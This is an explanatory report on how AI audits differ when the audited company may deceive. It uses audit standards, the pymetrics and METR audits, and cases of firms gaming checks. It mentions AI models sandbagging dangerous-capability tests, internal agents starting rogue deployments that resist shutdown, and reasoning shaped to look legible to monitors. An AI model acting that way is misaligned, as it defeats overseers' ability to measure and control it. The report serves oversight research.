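# Trust and Suspicion in AI Auditing: How Audits Change When the Audited Company May Be Dishonest

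## What does an AI audit assume about the company being audited?

An audit is an independent check of what an organisation claims or does. The auditor measures the claim or conduct against a stated standard and reports the result to people who cannot check for themselves. Shareholders rely on financial audits because they cannot go through a company's books, and the customers, insurers and governments who depend on AI companies are in much the same position. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in detail how to audit frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level. They want auditors to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its practices with the law, industry norms and its own policies. Many frontier developers have published such policies as safety frameworks, which describe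 how they will manage their most serious risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often cannot tell whether the companies keep to them.

An auditor examines an auditee, and in an internal audit both belong to the same organisation. Internal teams usually have the most access. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), they may have full access to a model's internals and training, while outside researchers can often only query the released product. But Apollo Research, which audits AI companies from outside, suggests in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) that internal auditors may be lenient to avoid seeming to slow their colleagues down. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent.

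A third-party audit requires a separate organisation with safeguards against conflicts of interest. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) counts an outside contractor without such safeguards as an internal auditor. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor.

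Independent auditors can make different assumptions about the company they audit. They may take its statements as true, allow for mistakes and carelessness, or plan for attempts to mislead them. The conclusion of a trust-based audit holds only if the company is honest in what it says and hands over. In a deception-robust audit, the auditor designs the work so that the conclusion holds even if the company tries to deceive.

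### Error, negligence and deception

A false claim can come from error (an honest mistake), negligence (a failure to take due care) or deception (an intentional attempt to mislead). Financial auditors use only two categories. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing rules that many countries use. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) distinguishes fraud from error only by whether the underlying act was intentional, so negligence counts as error. This report treats negligence separately because different evidence reveals it.

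An auditor can find errors by redoing the company's calculations or rerunning its tests and comparing the results. The auditor has the material to do this because nobody is hiding anything. To find negligence, the auditor checks whether people follow the company's rules in daily practice by interviewing them and pulling the records of particular decisions.

Deception is harder to detect than error because the deceiver may have prepared the records and the interviewees. The IAASB lists forgery, deliberate failure to record transactions and false statements to the auditor among the methods of deception, and warns that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. Procedures that detect errors may not detect fraud, and fraud by managers is more likely to go undetected than fraud by employees, because managers can often alter the records or override the controls. To catch fraud, an auditor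 needs evidence that the company did not produce or could not have changed without leaving a trace, such as a supplier's records or a whistleblower's account.

### An invented claim

Suppose a developer announces: "We test every model above a set capability level for dangerous abilities before any of our staff use it." Dangerous abilities might include helping to make a weapon or breaking into computer networks. Real companies do something similar. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) mentions that before Anthropic deployed its model Claude Mythos Preview internally, it carried out a 24-hour review that included checks on whether the model was deliberately underperforming in dangerous-capability tests. It is sensible for developers to make promises about staff use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers increasingly use their most capable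 models in-house, often with high autonomy and access to sensitive systems, and that outsiders can assess little of this use without direct access to the developer's systems and practices.

To support its claim, the invented developer gives the auditor a written policy and a register of twelve models. Each row lists the date a model was tested and the later date when staff first had access to it. The register omits a thirteenth model above the set level, which engineers used for six weeks before anyone tested it.

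This could have happened through error. A bug in the script that computes capability scores could have put the thirteenth model just below the testing threshold, so that everyone involved believed no test was due. The auditor could not detect the bug from the policy and the register alone, but would find the mistake if they also had the score sheets for all the company's models and recomputed the scores.

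A company may also fail to follow its own policy through negligence. For example, a policy may require "the responsible team" to score each new model when nobody has decided which team that is. A research group then trains an existing model further, notices that it has become much better at writing code, and starts using it without having it scored. An auditor who reads only the policy will conclude that the company has a working procedure. The auditor would learn more by spending ten minutes asking an engineer in the research group which model she uses and who scored it.

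In the deceptive version, managers knew that the model was over the threshold and did not want to wait. They left it out of the register, logged its training under another project's name, and signed a statement that the register was complete. They also altered the score sheets and briefed the engineers. The auditor needs evidence that the managers do not control, such as hardware records showing weeks of computing that no listed model accounts for, or testimony from an engineer who decides to talk.

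The register and the policy are identical in each version, so an auditor who does no more than read them will reach the same favourable verdict every time. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of failure "portfolio blindness". The auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company, which can happen without anyone lying.

An auditor who finds the thirteenth model may still not learn why it was missing. The IAASB acknowledges that auditors have difficulty telling fraud from error when a figure depends on judgement, and it leaves others to decide whether fraud occurred in the legal sense. Deciding whether a model is "above" a capability level can easily require the same kind of judgement.

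### Representations, completeness and access

The managers' signed statement is a representation, a formal claim by the audited company that something is true, which the auditor may accept or test. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, has treated such statements as part of the evidence but not as a substitute for the auditor's own procedures. Under *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, asking company staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works. It also ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence the auditor obtains indirectly.

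Lam and colleagues, who have audited hiring algorithms under a New York City law, instead recommend that the company run the tests and the auditor judge the evidence it submits. This saves effort where the company has a capable internal audit team, and it spares auditors from judging tests they ran themselves, which they may lack the distance to criticise. That concern about auditors is fair, but the procedure does not guard against a company that submits false results. An audit done this way is trust-based unless the auditor can compare the submission with some other source.

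Completeness means that the auditor has seen everything relevant, whether or not what they saw is correct. The invented claim depends on completeness because it contains the word "every". Suppose that one of the twelve rows in the register is false. An auditor who checks four rows at random has a one in three chance of picking the false one, and an auditor who checks all twelve is certain to pick it. But if a thirteenth model has no row, the auditor has no chance of finding it by checking rows. To test completeness, the auditor has to start outside the register, for example with computing records, and check whether each model found there has a row.

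How much an auditor can find out also depends on access to the models, which usually comes in three levels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model and observe its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model fully, including its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its behaviour. Sources draw the boundaries between these levels slightly differently. Brundage and colleagues class a model's written-out reasoning as grey-box material, while *Expanding External Access* notes that black-box testers sometimes see it too.

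Even white-box access would do little to verify the pre-use testing claim. An auditor with the weights of all twelve listed models could learn a lot about what each can do, but not when staff first used it. To find the dates, the auditor would need the company's deployment records and what *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, data and internal evaluation results.

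### Cooperation and trust

Whether a company helps its auditor is a separate question from whether the auditor's conclusion depends on the company's honesty. A cooperative audit, which the auditor carries out with the company's help and access, may be trust-based or deception-robust, and so may an audit without any help. People often confuse the two questions, and the vocabulary adds to the confusion. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) is about audits that outsiders carry out without the developer's cooperation. "Adversarial" there means only that the developer takes no part, though the word makes these audits sound deception-robust.

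METR, a non-profit that evaluates the autonomous capabilities of AI models, has cooperated with OpenAI and relied partly on its word. When METR assessed GPT-5 before release, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that the answers increased its confidence that the test results were not misleading. The arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol was similar. METR (2026) received access to the model and its raw reasoning, along with updated answers to a list of key claims. It disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR could measure the model directly, but any conclusions that depend on OpenAI's answers are only as reliable as those answers.

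An outsider's review can also rely on a company's honesty, even if the company doesn't cooperate. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares developers' published reports on chemical and biological testing with a checklist for good reporting. Its findings about how fully the companies report don't depend on the reports being true, but any inference about the tests the companies actually ran does.

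METR tested two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks both evaluations "No company involvement". DeepSeek publishes the weights of these models, so a tester can run them on hardware that DeepSeek does not control, without relying on the company's help or honesty. The evaluations cover only the published models, not whatever DeepSeek's staff use internally. A tester who can reach a model only through the developer's own servers still has to trust the developer, which could recognise the tester's queries and answer them differently from everyone else's.

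A company can cooperate fully with an audit whose rules presume that it may cheat. States have done this in arms control by opening missile facilities to each other's inspectors, a precedent that Brundage and colleagues mention. The host lets the inspectors in and helps them do their work, and the inspection is valuable because they do not take the host's word. A developer could open its computing records, offices and staff to an auditor on the same terms. The most suspicious audits probably need the most cooperation, because auditors cannot inspect a data centre from outside.

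### Degrees of trust, and two ways to be wrong

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, financial auditors should assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest. In practice, auditors always accept some things without testing them, and the more numerous and important those things are, the more they are trusting the company. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) offers a useful test, which is whether the auditee, or a firm that supplies or hosts its systems, could have altered the evidence without detection. An auditor can apply this test to each piece of evidence separately. The invented developer's register does badly on it. A cloud provider's own copy of its invoices does better, unless the provider is part of the deception.

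Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, argue that each additional thing an auditor knows about a system makes the audit more efficient but also more reliant on the company's truthfulness, unless the auditor can verify the information independently. For instance, an auditor given a full set of weights still has to establish that these are the weights the company is using.

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion is meant to give the people who rely on it. Financial auditors aim for "reasonable assurance", which the PCAOB defines as high but not absolute. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from heavy reliance on company statements to continuous checks for active deception. At any level, the auditor can pass a bad company or fail a good one. Financial auditors use the term "audit risk" for the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion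 on accounts that are materially wrong, but not for the risk of faulting accounts that are sound.

The opposite mistake, failing an honest company, can be common even when the auditor is careful. Suppose 100 developers make the pre-use testing claim, and five of them make it falsely. If an auditor catches four of the five and wrongly fails four of the 95 honest developers, an error rate of about 4%, half of the companies that fail are honest. A more suspicious auditor tends to fail more honest companies, because treating every gap in the records as concealment catches more deceivers but also more companies that merely keep poor files. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, but they also propose arbitration and a chance for the company to correct factual errors. Without safeguards like these, a developer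 that tested all thirteen of its models but lost one set of logs would get the same verdict as one that tested only twelve.

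## What can an audit based on trust and cooperation achieve?

An auditor who accepts a company's records as genuine can spend the whole budget analyzing them, without having to trace every model through computing invoices or interview engineers away from their managers. The auditor gets access quickly because the company grants it voluntarily. Engineers who don't feel accused are probably more willing to share their concerns, and a company that hears about a fault in private can fix it before the auditor publishes. Such audits fall under AAL-1, the lowest of the proposed AI Assurance Levels.

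A cooperative audit is well suited to finding honest mistakes, because the people who wrote the code and ran the numbers can explain their work. What else it can achieve depends on its terms. A university team that examined a hiring company in 2020 and METR, which worked with frontier developers in 2026, both published unusually full accounts of the terms of their audits.

### The pymetrics audit

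Pymetrics was a start-up whose software helped employers decide which job applicants to interview. Applicants played short online games adapted from psychology experiments, and a statistical model compared their play with that of the employer's best current staff. The company claimed that every model it deployed met the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment regulation. Under this rule, the pass rate of the lowest-scoring group should be at least 80% of the pass rate of the highest-scoring group. For example, if 50% of men pass, at least 40% of women should.

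Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, led a team that checked this claim in summer 2020. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues called the arrangement a "cooperative audit" and hoped other companies would copy it. Four pymetrics employees, including the chief executive, were co-authors, though the auditors state that the company did not materially write or alter the methods or results.

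The auditors and the company agreed on the audit's scope in advance. Under Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement* with pymetrics, the team would check that every model ready for deployment scored at least 0.8, and that pymetrics did not deploy any model it could not bring up to that score. The auditors agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combined groups such as Black women. They also did not assess whether the games measured anything useful for a job. In HR Brew's *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), Wilson said he did not feel entirely qualified to judge this, since he is not a cognitive scientist.

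Pymetrics paid the university a grant of $104,465 for about four months' work. It had no right to edit the findings, but it had 30 days to start fixing any problem before the auditors published, and could have its repairs described in the report.

The auditors got far more access than an outsider would. They spent a day with staff, received internal manuals and read the source code. They also received eight of the working files in which pymetrics data scientists build models. One was a blank template, and seven came from completed client projects, including one with all its data.

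The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, and the models did not use race or sex as inputs. The team then posed as a dishonest client and fed the software manipulated data about the client's "best" employees. Each time, the software either removed the bias or failed to produce a model that could go forward. However, the auditors found that nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from uploading a model without checking it for bias. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable. They also found that some racial groups had more missing game data than others, so they tried several ways of filling the gaps. The choice of method made no substantive difference to the fairness results.

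Pymetrics volunteered a good deal of information. For example, it gave the auditors a copy of an internal study it had already done on whether applicants who state their race and sex differ from those who don't, which could distort its bias tests.

Wilson's team looked hard for cheating by clients and individual employees, but declared an "assumption of good faith" towards pymetrics itself. They assumed that the documents, code and data they received matched what the company really used. Afterwards they watched a pymetrics data scientist build and deploy a model, and treated this as confirmation. The check would catch an innocent mix-up between two versions of the code, but a company set on deceiving its auditors could stage a demonstration. Pymetrics also drew the random sample of client projects itself. The auditors tried to keep their tests secret, but the contract already described one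 of them, which was to train a model on data from a group that was entirely or almost entirely white men.

### What the critics said, and what later data showed

*Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, from the think tank Brookings, compared this audit favourably with one of HireVue, another hiring company. HireVue's auditors reviewed documents about a single assessment and talked to staff and outsiders, but did not analyse the data themselves. The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms?* (2021) reported that many people accused HireVue of using the result as a publicity stunt. Brookings credited Wilson's team with "a meaningful level of public transparency" but noted that it had not disclosed specific bias statistics for finished models. Brookings also recommended that auditors generally not assume good faith and that they examine code and data for signs of manipulation.

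Other critics were concerned less with honesty than with the scope and independence of audits. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, cited the pymetrics audit as an example of an audit with a narrow scope set in advance by the developer. They wanted auditors to ask whether playing games can reveal aptitude for a job, a premise they regard as pseudo-scientific. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, which offers training in AI auditing, told HR Brew that reports like those on pymetrics and HireVue were "a consulting gig". He wanted independent standards, certified auditors and no feedback to the company.

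Later evidence supports the complaint about scope. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million real applications that pymetrics had screened between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. But employers fill one position at a time, so Bommasani and colleagues also calculated the ratio for each position. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin.

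Pymetrics could have been completely honest with Wilson's team and still produced these results. The team examined the tests pymetrics ran before deployment on a reference group of earlier players. Real applicants for a particular job may differ from that group. Wilson and colleagues said they could not directly audit how representative the group was, and they left pymetrics's annual checks on live models out of scope. A more suspicious audit with the same scope would also have missed the problem.

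Bommasani and colleagues also depended on cooperation from pymetrics, which supplied their data under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit, restrict or veto the research. A willing company can evidently give outside researchers data that could lead to embarrassing findings about it.

### METR's pilot with four frontier developers

METR tried a cooperative audit on a larger scale for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents they use internally, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

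The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, it wrote a single public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, but they had no right to approve the text. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

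METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and shut them down. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR says its broad access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. Some of the evidence came from incidents that companies had reported to METR privately, which an outsider testing only public models would not have known about.

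METR acknowledged that "this pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the release of its information, which came after the private report. A company that disliked its report could therefore have left without readers knowing it had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR noted these changes only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that several interesting details supporting its main claims were left out without a note.

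METR also restrained itself to preserve its working relationships with the companies. It challenged relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR cites these relationships as part of the reason, though most careful authors would drop such a claim anyway.

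An outsider also has little way to check that the model a company shares is the best it has. If one of the four companies had withheld a stronger model, METR could have tested the models it received perfectly and still set its limit on the risk too low. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' written reasoning to look legible. This mattered because METR concluded that reading the reasoning was likely to work for monitoring the models. METR called for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments, and it lists a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October 2026.

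### Can a cooperative auditor disagree?

An auditor who needs the company's goodwill may be reluctant to criticise it, and METR's account of the pilot gives that worry some support. But in May 2026 METR published a critical review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, writing, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026).

Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50%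 chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

Five of the 16 had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also thought that the survey's title and wording could nudge staff towards reassuring answers, as could following up only with people who gave worrying ones. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed those people hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

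METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had seen only the evidence in that report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

METR learned about the missing answer because Anthropic told it, which is how cooperation should work. Anthropic had let a small METR team question its staff in a shared chat channel, and the detail came out there. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, more than a month before it finished its review, and expected Anthropic to correct the survey result. It therefore wrote an updated review without that criticism. It also published the original and recommended that people read that version, so Anthropic could correct its mistake while the record of it remained public.

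Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it did not, and it made no redactions. One critical review published under a veto right is weak evidence of how a company would treat a more damaging one, because outsiders never read the reviews a company blocks. Unlike the pilot, with its silent exit, this review had some protection against a hidden veto, because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way. People could therefore have noticed if it never appeared.

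The disagreement was also fairly comfortable, because METR shared Anthropic's view of the risk itself. They disagreed more in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By then Anthropic had begun to give a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Because METR had secured the right to disclose this, readers know how much they are missing, although they cannot check METR's reasoning against the evidence.

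So cooperative auditors can disagree with a company's central argument, although METR's criticism still started from what Anthropic chose to tell it.

### What would fail if the company had lied

Some of these findings would hold even if the company had lied. METR's main objection to the staff survey would stand even if Anthropic had invented every answer, because a survey whose lowest option is "below 50%" cannot establish that a risk is very low. METR accepted that Opus 4.6 posed little risk largely because of its own tests and the model's public use. If a company in the pilot had hidden a stronger model, METR's warning about small rogue deployments would, if anything, have been too mild. Lies by the company would mainly undermine the reassuring conclusions.

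| Conclusion | It would fail if |
|---|---|
| Pymetrics's standard process produced only models that passed the four-fifths rule before deployment | the company used different code in practice, or left awkward projects out of the pool from which it drew the sample |
| Pymetrics's checklist and second reviewer gave reasonable protection against a biased model | staff skipped these steps on projects that the auditors did not see |
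| Uneven answers to the question about race and sex were unlikely to have distorted pymetrics's bias tests | the company altered its internal study or left out unfavourable results |
| Agents inside the four developers could not make a rogue deployment highly robust | a developer held back a more capable model, or overstated its monitoring and security |
| Reading models' written reasoning was likely to work as a way of monitoring them | a developer had trained the reasoning to look legible and denied it |
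| Anthropic's summary of its staff survey, once corrected, matched the underlying evidence | Anthropic had also altered or left out answers in what it sent to METR |

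## What evidence is there that audited companies mislead or cut corners?

How much those "ifs" matter depends on how companies behave when outsiders check them. Formal audits of AI companies are too recent to have left much of a record, so most documented cases come from social media platforms and hiring software. The people checking were often regulators, journalists or academics rather than auditors under contract but, as in an audit, the company they were checking controlled most of their evidence. Some of the cases look like deception and some like negligence. In others, the company obstructed the check by making evidence hard to get. In the rest, the company's intent is unclear.

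### Meta's ad library in Japan

Meta runs a public database, the Ad Library, where anyone can search the ads on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators were upset about a flood of scam ads on these platforms, including fraudulent investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. According to a Reuters investigation reprinted in Carrier Management (2025), Meta realised that the regulators were searching the library as a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling scams, and its staff set out to improve Meta's results on that test.

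According to internal Meta documents reported by Reuters, staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam ads in the library. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. They wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". According to a later memo, staff found fewer than 100 suspected scam ads in the last week of the effort and none in its last four days. A prominent legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule.

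Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" and used it in markets including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Staff built keyword lists for individual countries to match what regulators there might search for. They also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which left out ads Meta had already blocked. Meta's systems also repeated their enforcement checks on every ad that came up in a new search, so an investigator who searched for a keyword Meta had not anticipated could trigger a clean-up.

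Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading because Meta also removed them from its platforms. He said that fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platforms, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

The regulators were using their searches as a sample, and the clean-up made that sample unrepresentative, even though Stone is right that each deletion removed a real scam. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches bring up 200 of them. Deleting those 200 removes only 2% of the scams, but the regulators' searches now find none. Meta's staff wrote about managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads, which is direct evidence that they wanted to change what regulators believed. If Reuters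 reported the documents accurately, this was deception, even though Meta didn't need to tell the regulators anything false.

The documents also suggest a motive. Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion, and that it could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking those it could not verify. In its own tests in markets that required verification, scam ads fell by as much as 29%. Meta did verify advertisers in Taiwan, where regulators threatened to fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam ad and staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profits there. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and said verification was only one of several useful measures.

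On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users in the EU from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million ads in the past year (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026). The Commission's announcement concerns how Meta assesses and reduces the risk of scams, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Reuters' report about Japan.

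### Why a check that the company can watch is weak

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) opens with the Japanese case. A company that can see an auditor's queries can correct only its answers to those queries, which is usually much cheaper than fixing the system. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars that lowered their emissions when they detected a test.

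A company may not have to change much to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor sends a model 400 applications, half from each of two groups, and compares the approval rates. Godinot and colleagues calculate that if the gap is one percentage point above the permitted limit, the company can pass by changing two answers. The auditor would probably not notice two unusual decisions among 400. Statistical tests can sometimes show that a company has swapped in a different model, but an auditor who assumes good faith has no reason to run them.

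An audit can also mislead without any dishonesty when the company's engineers know which questions the auditor asks. They will naturally start by fixing the problems those questions would reveal. The results then accurately reflect the system's behaviour on the audit questions but make its behaviour elsewhere look better than it is.

### Research data that was changed, faulty or withheld

In 2020 academics worked with Facebook on a large experiment about the US presidential election. For three months, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Facebook's algorithm. The team reported in *Science* in 2023 that the change had no significant effect on political polarisation. It also found that the chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic one, which made the algorithm seem to protect users from misinformation.

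During the experiment, Facebook introduced emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a response in *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) calculated that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by at least 24% while these changes were in force. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. Godinot and colleagues list the case as an example of an algorithm changing without notice during a study. However, Facebook had publicly announced some of its emergency measures at the time, and it had a good reason to take them. The case shows that a company can spoil a study without meaning to mislead anyone, but the evidence doesn't establish what Facebook's managers thought about the effect on the research.

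Facebook also supplied faulty data to Social Science One, a project set up in 2018 to give academics data on what people shared on the platform. Facebook repeatedly delayed releasing the data, citing the difficulty of protecting users' privacy. When researchers received it, they believed it covered all US users. In 2021 Facebook admitted that it had left out about half of them, those whose political leanings it could not detect. Researchers who used the data to study polarisation had therefore studied mainly the more politically engaged users.

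Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. Nothing in the public record contradicts this, so the case is best classed as error, or as negligence if a routine check would have caught the omission. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the problem when he noticed that the dataset did not match a report Facebook had published about its most popular posts. No one could have found the omission from the dataset alone, as with the invented developer's thirteenth model. But both sources came from Facebook, which could have made them agree if it had wanted to deceive him.

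Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large platforms must give researchers adequate access to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had breached this obligation (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to SCL's summary of the findings, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the companies may have put burdensome procedures in researchers' way, and researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data. Meta denied breaking the law (RTÉ, *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*), and TikTok said that the demands for access conflicted with EU privacy law.

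The Commission went further against X, formerly Twitter, fining it €120 million in December 2025, partly because of its treatment of researchers. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describes procedures "fraught with obstacles" and reports that researchers could no longer access the data independently. X appealed to an EU court but also submitted a compliance plan, which the Commission approved in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes legally binding commitments that Meta made in November 2026 on how users report illegal posts and challenge moderation decisions.

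These are cases of obstruction. A company may make access difficult because it has something to hide, because it worries about privacy, or because nobody there wants to spend money on a service for academics. The researchers cannot tell from outside which reason applies, and they lose the data whatever the reason.

Outsiders can occasionally test a company's explanation without its help. Some Twitter users complained of "shadow bans", in which the platform makes an account's posts hard to find without telling its owner. Twitter attributed the pattern to a bug. Erwan Le Merrer, a computer scientist, and his colleagues collected data on about 2.5 million accounts and found that 2.34% were shadow banned. One account was linked to 703 others through recent interactions, and 45.4% of those were shadow banned. Le Merrer explains in *Antagonistic audits of AIs* that if a bug struck accounts evenly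 at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 10³¹⁵. Twitter later took down its post attributing the pattern to a bug.

The calculation rules out a bug that affects accounts at random, but not one that spreads through groups of connected accounts, for example because a faulty filter penalises people for interacting with each other. Twitter's explanation was badly incomplete, but that is not enough to show that it lied.

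### Llama 4 and the chatbot leaderboard

LMArena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to rate each model, and developers advertise good ratings. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and announced a rating of 1417, then the second highest. But that rating came from a different model, an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. When LMArena tested the downloadable model, it came 32nd.

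LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters, and LMArena updated its rules. Meta said that it experiments with many custom versions, and it denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in the small print of its announcement, which counts against an intention to deceive, though a company that wanted readers to understand the difference would have explained it next to the score. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". His comment makes deception more likely, but it is one former executive's account, and Meta's intent remains in dispute.

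*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined LMArena's practice of letting developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the rating they liked best. The paper covers about two million of the site's comparisons and 243 models. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in the run-up to Llama 4.

Testing many versions raises the best score even if all the versions are equally good, because every rating contains some luck. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-rated of 27 equally good versions will be rated about 20 points too high on average. To measure this luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, and the copies' ratings differed by 17 points.

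They also found that some developers received far more of the site's data, which they could use to tune their models to its voters' preferences. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them. LMArena replied that any developer could test models before release under a published policy, and it disputed some of the paper's figures and analysis. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

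Private testing is hard to call cheating because the rules permitted it. Readers who took the ratings for independent measurements were still misled, even though each published vote could be genuine. The problem is one of completeness, since readers could not correct for the selection without knowing how many versions the developer had tried.

### Audits that employers didn't publish

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers that screen candidates with automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify the candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

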